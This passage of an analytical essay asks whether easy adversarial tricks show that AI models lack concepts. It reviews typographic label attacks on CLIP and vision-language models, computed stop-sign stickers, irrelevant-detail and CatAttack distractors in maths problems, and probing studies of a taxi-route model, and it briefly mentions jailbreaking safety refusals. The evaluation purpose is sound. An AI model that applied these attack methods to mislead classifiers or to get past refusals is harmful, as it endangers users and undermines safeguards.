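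The researchers then measured the effect by printing a word in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 pictures. On a picture of a chihuahua, the word "pizza" raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7% and cut that of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5%. Success varied between words. "Trash" made CLIP classify 95.4% of the pictures as a waste container, while "shark" made it classify 62.2% as a great white shark and "meow" 46.5% as a Siamese cat. The researchers had picked words that worked well, some through a computer search of class names, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse.

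The apple exploit probably doesn't show that CLIP lacks a concept of an apple beyond its surface appearance. The same study found units in the network that respond to one idea in very different forms. One responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. An older image classifier, by contrast, had a unit for human faces that barely responded to drawings or text.

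According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the attack works only on models that have units of this kind. If a network couldn't connect the word "iPod" with the object, putting that label on an apple wouldn't make the network call it an iPod. The exploit therefore depends on an ability that looks like evidence for a concept.

These units also respond to things merely associated with their main subject, so Goh and colleagues compare them to topics. They therefore aren't quite concepts in the sense used here. A supporter of the missing-concept view could argue that CLIP has a topic covering both iPods and the word "iPod", but doesn't distinguish an object from its name.

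CLIP may instead register both the apple and the word but give the word too much weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the picture's numbers contain 2 units in an "apple" direction and 3 in an "iPod" direction at right angles to it. The score is then 0.55 for "apple" and 0.83 for "iPod". If we halve the written word's contribution to 1.5 and leave "apple" at 2, the scores become 0.8 and 0.6, and CLIP gives the right answer. Researchers have since done something similar to real networks.

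### Turning down the text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer. These networks contain attention heads, which gather information from parts of the picture and add it to a running summary. The researchers put a wrong label on each picture, then trained simple classifiers to predict either the written word or the object from the summary after each layer. Accuracy for the word rose suddenly in the second half of the network and was above 99% at the last layer, while accuracy for the object rose gradually.

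The team then measured how much of each head's attention fell on the part of a picture that contained text. They silenced the most text-focused heads one by one, keeping a head silent only if this improved results on labelled pictures. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point, and never silenced more than 10.1% of the heads.

For the smallest network, accuracy on labelled pictures rose from 46.9% to 66.8%, compared with about 75% on pictures without labels. The change closed about 70% of the gap. The other networks gained between 16.7 and 22.1 points, and all of them lost less than one point on the unlabelled versions. The researchers could also weaken or strengthen the labels' effect by reducing or increasing the same heads' attention to the picture.

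Silencing a few heads can't teach a network what an apple looks like, so if accuracy recovers, the network must already have had much of the information it needed, and the text must have overridden it. This is stronger evidence than that of Wang and colleagues, who compared KataGo's channels without changing them.

People make a related error. In the Stroop effect, someone who knows their colours is slower and less accurate at naming the ink colour when the word "green" is printed in red. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a similar task and found a very high error rate. They point out that CLIP, unlike people, can't take longer over a difficult case.

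The right answer is also less clear for CLIP than in Go. Captions on the internet often repeat the words in a picture, as when someone posts a book cover with the title. By the standard of CLIP's training, "iPod" is not an absurd caption for a picture containing that word. A fairer set of options would include "an apple with a piece of paper saying iPod on it". People who tried more precise captions soon after the study found far fewer errors.

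### Newer models and mislabelled objects

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness on 1,162 photographs, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Each model had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would score 50%. For comparison, the researchers covered the writing with the colour of the note and left the rest of the picture unchanged.

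Accuracy fell by an average of 26 points across 99 CLIP-style models when the word was visible. The team also tested larger vision-language models, which combine an image component with a language model and can answer questions about pictures.

| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| A large version of OpenAI's CLIP | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 13B, which uses that CLIP model | 98.9% | 58.0% |
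| LLaVA 34B, which uses that CLIP model | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The models scored high when the word was covered, which shows that the writing caused the errors, not the sticky note or an unfamiliar object. The two LLaVA models use the same image component as the CLIP model in the first row, but the larger one answered correctly in 85% of cases. The image component must therefore pass on enough information to identify most of the objects, even when CLIP chooses the word. LLaVA has an advantage because it receives separate information about each part of the picture, while CLIP compares captions with a single summary of it.

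Silencing the text-focused heads might help models like LLaVA less, because written words can reach the language model through those separate parts. But *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that changing the image components of several large vision-language models, without retraining them, made the models substantially more accurate when answering questions about pictures with misleading text.

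For the written-word exploit, researchers have come close to measuring tolerance directly. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) asked two vision-language models about 600 pictures with misleading text. In some versions they changed how the text looked, for example by blurring it, rotating it by six degrees, using another font or halving its size. In others they changed what it meant by replacing the words with neutral ones or nonsense, or by removing them.

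| Version of the pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No misleading text | 88.9% |
| Misleading text | 57.1% |
| Same text, different appearance | 64.6% |
| Text with its meaning changed or removed | 86.6% |

The misleading text lowered the models' scores by 31.8 points. Changing the text's appearance still left a drop of 24.3 points, about three quarters of the effect, while changing its meaning left only about 7%. A person can therefore write the word untidily and still expect it to work, because the models respond to its meaning.

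A single handwritten word has little effect on the better models. GPT-4.1 mini, released in 2025, scored 99.1% on the photographs with sticky notes, but 54.8% on pictures with misleading text composed by a vision-language model. When Lu and colleagues replaced this text with irrelevant words, accuracy rose to 76.7%, so the text caused a good part of the errors. Anyone could copy out such a text by hand, but finding one that works may require a machine.

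İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, found a related weakness in more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They used a font that draws one message in thin, sharp outlines and another in soft shading over the same letters. Ten people read both messages in 96% of the 300 pictures. None of the six models read the shaded message in more than 1% of them, even when the instructions explained where to look.

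When the researchers shrank the pictures until the outlines disappeared, the models read the shaded message in at least 93.7% of cases. They could read shaded letters, but not while sharper ones were present. This resembles CLIP's trouble with labels, because in both cases one cue keeps the model from using another that it can use when the first is absent. But the task was to read text, so the result doesn't show whether these models would mistake a labelled apple for an iPod.

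### Stickers that a computer designed

In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues reported that a few black and white stickers could make a road-sign classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. People would still recognise the sign and might take the stickers for graffiti. The researchers had used a computer to calculate a pattern that would mislead the classifier across pictures taken from different distances and angles.

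Anyone who has the pattern can print it and stick it on a sign without understanding why it works. If a sign has 20 places for a sticker, and each can be black, white or empty, there are about 3.5 billion possible arrangements (3²⁰). The instruction "put black and white stickers on the sign" fits almost all of them, so a person can't use it to choose one that works.

The stickers also show why we have to specify which changes an exploit tolerates. They can work while the camera moves because the computer allowed for changes in distance and angle, but we can infer little from this about whether a person could vary the pattern itself. A handwritten label does tolerate that kind of variation, since a person can write a new word for a new object.

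The stickers still count against the classifier, because a person in its place would read the sign correctly. But that evidence comes from the defender's test, and it is no stronger when more people can apply the stickers. The classifier may be using non-robust features.

Researchers could test whether people can learn the underlying rule by showing them many successful patterns and asking them to design stickers for a sign they hadn't seen. If people's designs worked much more often than random ones, the patterns would have a structure people can grasp. Pelrine passed the equivalent test in Go.

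### When the inference carries over

An easy trick outside a game reveals a flawed concept only if the system misclassifies what it detects and no competing cue explains the error. People also have to agree on the right answer, because there are no rules to settle it as there are in Go.

| Trick | Is the error in classification? | Is there another explanation? | Do people agree on the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
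| Somersaulting Marines | Yes | Possibly a low detection rate in general | Yes |
| Cone on a driverless taxi | Not shown | A blocked view or a safety rule | Yes, the car should stop |
| Handwritten label on an apple | Yes | The written word outweighs the object | Yes, if the question is clearly about the object |
| Computed stickers on a stop sign | Yes | Possibly non-robust features | Yes |

The stickers do well on these conditions but fail an earlier one, because people can't state a rule for making new stickers. The somersaults come closest to the Go case. A record of how often the system detected people walking normally could remove the main doubt about them.

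A model may have a flawed concept even when a competing cue is present. If CLIP had still failed to identify the apple after researchers reduced the text's influence, the written word would not have fully explained the error. Removing the cue is therefore a better test of the concept than pointing out that the cue exists.

People can disagree about how to apply even a familiar concept. Suppose someone places a life-size photograph of a soldier in front of a person detector, and the detector labels it a person. A security guard might call that a false alarm, while someone sorting photographs might want that result. Before treating the label as an error, researchers would have to say what the detector is for and ask people who don't know about the trick how they would classify the same scene.

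## Language models and errors that anyone can provoke in plain words

Anyone can type any text into a language model, including a string of meaningless characters that a computer took days to find, just as anyone can print a computed pattern and stick it on a stop sign. Typing a string that works therefore shows much less about a model's concepts than winning a game of Go by hand. The closest equivalent of Pelrine's games is a trick that a person can learn as a rule, apply to new questions and put in their own words.

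Rewording is the natural way to test a text exploit's tolerance, meaning how much of its effect survives inexact execution. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, but only 50% when a certain sentence is added. Several people then rewrite the sentence without changing its meaning. If accuracy with their versions averages 58%, they still cause 32 points of the original 40-point drop, or 80% of the effect. If accuracy returns to 88%, only 5% of the effect remains, and the exploit depended on the exact words.

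As a control, researchers also have to check that a trick does more damage than an ordinary change of wording or layout, because harmless changes can affect language models too. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites earlier work in which changes of format alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points on a single task.

### An irrelevant detail in a sum

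One trick that people can learn as a rule is to give an arithmetic problem an extra detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), using problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school exercises. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They added the irrelevant details in a further set.

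In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 22.3% |
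| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The details differed from problem to problem, so the trick doesn't depend on one particular phrase, and a person could easily invent more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from similar exercises in which such a detail did call for a subtraction. If so, the models were using an approximate rule, "use every number", which usually works because most school problems contain only the numbers they need.

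They went further and concluded that the models couldn't reason logically, partly because scores also tended to fall when only the names and numbers changed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dispute this part of the evidence. They retested 20 of the 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the change in four of the eight. For five of the eight, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

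Długosz and colleagues didn't examine the irrelevant details, which had a much larger effect. Adding them lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points, a drop too large to be explained by chance, since its scores on different sets of these problems typically varied by four or five points.

These scores are for models from 2024. Golsefid later built 4,473 tests from the same 100 original problems and gave them to o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model Phi-4 mini. The tests included paraphrases, spelling mistakes, irrelevant sentences, padding and contradictory instructions, at up to five levels of severity. Golsefid counted a model as having collapsed at the first severity level where its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems.

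Paraphrases and other surface changes had little effect on the stronger models. The added context also had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed. So the trick that had cut GPT-4o's score by a third in 2024 no longer worked reliably on every model. None of the four was among the leading models of 2026, so the results don't show whether the trick still works on those.

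Newer models might also do well on GSM-Symbolic because its problems have been public since 2024. A fairer test would use new problems. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which researchers commissioned 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K in difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading families showed little or no gap. A gap could mean that a model had memorised the old problems or that the new ones were harder in some way nobody had matched.

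### A remark about cats

In the kiwi problem, a person may reasonably wonder whether the small kiwis count. An unrelated remark after the question leaves less room for that doubt. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer search for remarks that would cause errors when added to any mathematics problem. The method is called CatAttack, after a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives.

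GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote problems to try to make DeepSeek V3, a cheaper stand-in for the real target, answer them incorrectly. It succeeded on 574 of the 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had originally solved. The real target, DeepSeek R1, is trained to reason step by step, and it also answered 114 of the altered problems incorrectly. When people checked these, only about 60% still had the same meaning as the original problem.

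From the altered problems that had kept their meaning, the researchers took three additions that could follow any problem:

- the remark about cats
- advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings
- a question suggesting a wrong answer, such as whether the answer could be around 175

Rajeev and colleagues tested the three additions on 225 new problems. They report that DeepSeek R1 went wrong 1.5% of the time without an addition, and that at least one of the three misled it in 4.5% of cases. They describe this as a threefold increase, but if each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of error, at least one of three attempts would fail about 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³), even without any additions.

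A smaller model trained on R1's output gives a similar result. Its combined rate was 8.0%, and three ordinary attempts at its normal error rate would give about 8.2%. These calculations probably overstate the effect of chance, because errors tend to fall on the same hard problems. But the combined figures are still poor evidence that the additions work.

The figures for each addition are more useful. On R1, the suggested answer doubled the error rate and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7, while the remark about cats left it unchanged. On the smaller model, the remark about cats raised errors by 24%. Neither result for the cat remark supports the paper's headline claim that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. A doubling from 1.5% to 3% is only three or four more mistakes in 225 problems.

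The additions also made some answers longer. With them, 16.2% of R1's responses and 9.9% of those from OpenAI's o1 were more than twice their original length. Some of this would have happened anyway, since the length of a model's answer varies between attempts.

The most effective addition on R1 is a suggested wrong number, which is also the easiest to teach because anyone can suggest one. But people are susceptible to it too. Psychologists call this the anchoring effect: people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one. Before treating the error as a sign of something the model lacks, researchers would have to put the same suggestions to people solving the same problems. They would also have to test many unrelated remarks in different words to find out whether any has a reliable effect.

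### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Some failures occur without a misleading sentence. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and it did so correctly. When they asked it to complete a poem in that form, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. Asked whether the word rhymed, GPT-4o correctly said no.

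The argument starts from how exams work. When a student answers a few questions correctly, the examiner infers that the student understands the whole concept. This is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

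To put this formally, let f be a way of interpreting a concept, which marks each possible example as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. A language model may interpret the concept in ways no person would, so it can answer the same questions correctly and still misunderstand it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

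One study tested whether seven models could use the concepts they could define, across 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When the definition was correct, they still failed 40% of requests to produce an example and 40% of requests to edit one. They were wrong about 27% of the time on yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

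If having a concept means being able to sort cases, a model that misclassifies a quarter of the examples has a flawed concept, even if it can recite the definition. But flawed concepts may not explain all the errors. Some of the psychology questions required judging whether posts from an online forum showed a particular bias, and experts can disagree about that more easily than about the number of syllables in a haiku.

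Mancoridis and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that a good examiner would ask for more than a definition. When they also required correct answers to several yes-or-no questions, performance on further questions improved only modestly. The second is that people might fail these tasks too. They reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. Each example is persuasive, but we would need people's scores on the whole test to know how much of the 40% is peculiar to machines.

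The team also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later to classify what they had produced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o contradicted themselves about 30% of the time. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which reason step by step before answering, did so about 2% of the time. But R1's consistency didn't show that it understood the concepts, since it still failed 39% of the requests to produce an example and 52% of those to edit one.

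All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the failure rates may not apply to their successors. Whatever the rates, the argument about exams would apply to any system that can make mistakes people don't make, as KataGo does with rings.

### A taxi model and its map

An adversary found KataGo's weakness by searching for it. Other researchers have looked for flawed concepts without an adversary, by working out what a model's ordinary predictions imply about the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained small language models on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route was a list of turns, and the models had to predict the next turn.

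The most accurate model chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But when the researchers drew the street map that its routes implied, the map contained streets running in physically impossible directions. They then took routes from the true map and added random errors at the model's error rate. The map they reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips didn't seem to explain the result. The model also did much worse when the researchers kept forcing it to take detours. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the true map.

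Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found a good map inside the same model (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026). For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the network's internal activity whether the taxi was there. They then activated the pattern for one intersection and gave the model a turn to make. In 76.6% of cases, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection, and in 93.3% the correct one was among the top five.

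According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model makes errors because it misidentifies its current location. It stores patterns for 4,516 intersections in a small part of the network, so the patterns overlap. Suppose the pattern for the true intersection has a strength of 100, and another pattern overlaps with it by 0.65. The second pattern then has a strength of 65, and 35 units of noise can make the two equal. If the true signal weakens to 40, 14 units are enough. The true signal does weaken on long routes far from the destination, which were very rare in training, and the model sometimes picks a turn that is legal only at the wrong intersection.

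Most of these mix-ups are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. When the model does make an illegal turn, researchers can find the cause by intervening. In one type of failure, clearing the noise removed about 90% of the probability that the model had given to illegal turns. Strengthening the signal for the true position also helped. A similar experiment could settle whether KataGo miscounts liberties, since researchers would change the suspected cause and check whether the error goes away.

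The taxi model was more competent than its performance suggested, and the 2024 study mistook its performance for its competence. Its behaviour is still unreliable, which would matter more to a passenger than its internal map. The researchers could strengthen the right signal because they knew where the taxi was. Without their help, the model made an illegal move on 8.5% of long test routes and 25.6% of routes with forced detours.

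The result is also a reason for caution about a similar finding in physics. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which Vafa also worked on, describes a model that accurately predicts the paths of planets. When the researchers gave it a small amount of further information and had it extrapolate to the forces on the planets, its predictions followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. This is good evidence that the model doesn't apply Newton's law to a new task. Given the taxi study, it is weaker evidence that the network contains nothing like the law.

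### Three explanations for a plain-words failure

When a model subtracts the small kiwis, it may lack the concept of counting objects regardless of size. It may also have the concept but be distracted by the detail, or take the detail as a hint about what the questioner wants. In other cases, a model may be able to work out the right answer but give a different one because another goal, such as obeying an instruction, takes priority.

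A model that lacks a concept should make errors even on plain questions. Researchers could ask how many kiwis are in a bowl of ten if three are small. A model that answers seven probably has the concept wrong, while one that answers ten can ignore size in a question this simple. Removing the written label from the apple follows the same logic. Stronger models seem more likely to answer ten, given how well they do on problems like the kiwi one without the extra detail, but those scores alone don't prove it.

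It is plausible that a model misreads the questioner's intent, because people normally mention only what matters. The philosopher Paul Grice made this one of his principles of conversation, and it applies even more strongly to school exercises. In another of Mirzadeh and colleagues' problems, someone buys ten loaves and ten muffins, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't change what they cost, but a reader could easily think the questioner wanted it taken into account. A wrong answer to that problem is therefore weaker evidence of a flawed concept than a wrong answer to the kiwi problem.

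Mirzadeh and colleagues showed the models eight solved problems in which the right solution ignored an irrelevant detail. Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Showing eight solved versions of the same problem, without the detail, left some models' scores about the same but helped others considerably. Examples should have helped if the models had merely misread the task, so that explanation is less likely for the models that didn't improve. But these were small models, and a model may fail to learn from examples for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested.

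The clearest sign of a competing goal is a wrong answer given alongside the information that corrects it. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) describes a case in which the user had asked for practical examples. The model chose the answer that a cat has nine lives, then explained that this was a popular saying and not a scientific fact. It seems to have chosen this answer because it was trying to provide an example. If it answers correctly when the user expresses no preference, the error isn't due to a missing fact.

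A person can deliberately create the same kind of conflict by giving contradictory instructions. The performance of all four models Golsefid tested collapsed when she left the problem intact but added instructions such as an order to ignore part of it. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, because the models could solve most of the problems without the added instructions. They may not have been wrong to obey, since a user is normally entitled to change a request. The models also tended to calculate an answer to questions with an impossible premise, though they usually recognised when essential information was missing. They may have failed to notice the impossibility, or they may habitually treat every question as an exercise with a solution.

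Rajeev and colleagues describe how attackers have got past safety refusals with both machine-optimised strings and ordinary wording. A model may still recognise harm even when ordinary wording gets past its refusals.

### Telling a model about its mistake

Developers replace language models often, which makes an old failure harder to interpret. A trick may stop working because the new model has a better concept, or because its developers trained it on that trick. KataGo's retrained networks beat the old ring attacks but lost to new ones, and researchers could show this because they had the networks and knew roughly what had gone into their training. Outsiders rarely know what changed between two commercial models, so they have to test both on new problems that follow the same rule. A trick that keeps working through several generations, and on models from different companies, is stronger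 evidence of a shared flaw.

A person can also warn a language model in advance, which nobody could do with KataGo. Suppose that after a general warning that some details may not matter, a model stops subtracting small kiwis and also ignores irrelevant prices and dates. It must already have had most of what it needed to tell which details matter, which would weaken the case for a missing concept. If the warning works only when it mentions kiwis, the result shows little, because the warning supplied the answer. If the model still fails after a clear warning, that would strengthen the case, especially if it could restate the warning correctly.

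Correction after the error is harder to interpret, since a model may change its answer just because somebody questioned it. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right and reverses every answer when asked whether it is sure. It will correct all 20 mistakes but also get the other 80 questions wrong. To test this fairly, researchers would challenge right and wrong answers in the same words and compare how often each changes. They would also repeat some of the questions without a challenge, since a model can change its answer by chance.

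If a model passes that test, it can distinguish at least some of its mistakes from its correct answers. GPT-4o did this with its failed rhyme, which suggests it could recognise a rhyme better than it could produce one. KataGo offers less opportunity for this check, because its estimate often changes only when the capture is one move away.

The correction normally lasts only as long as the conversation. Unless the system stores what happened or its developers train it further, the next person can provoke the same error. A trick that works in every new conversation is therefore as repeatable as Pelrine's was against a fixed version of KataGo. But if one general remark reliably stops the trick, the repeated failures are better evidence of how the model responds by default than of what it cannot work out.
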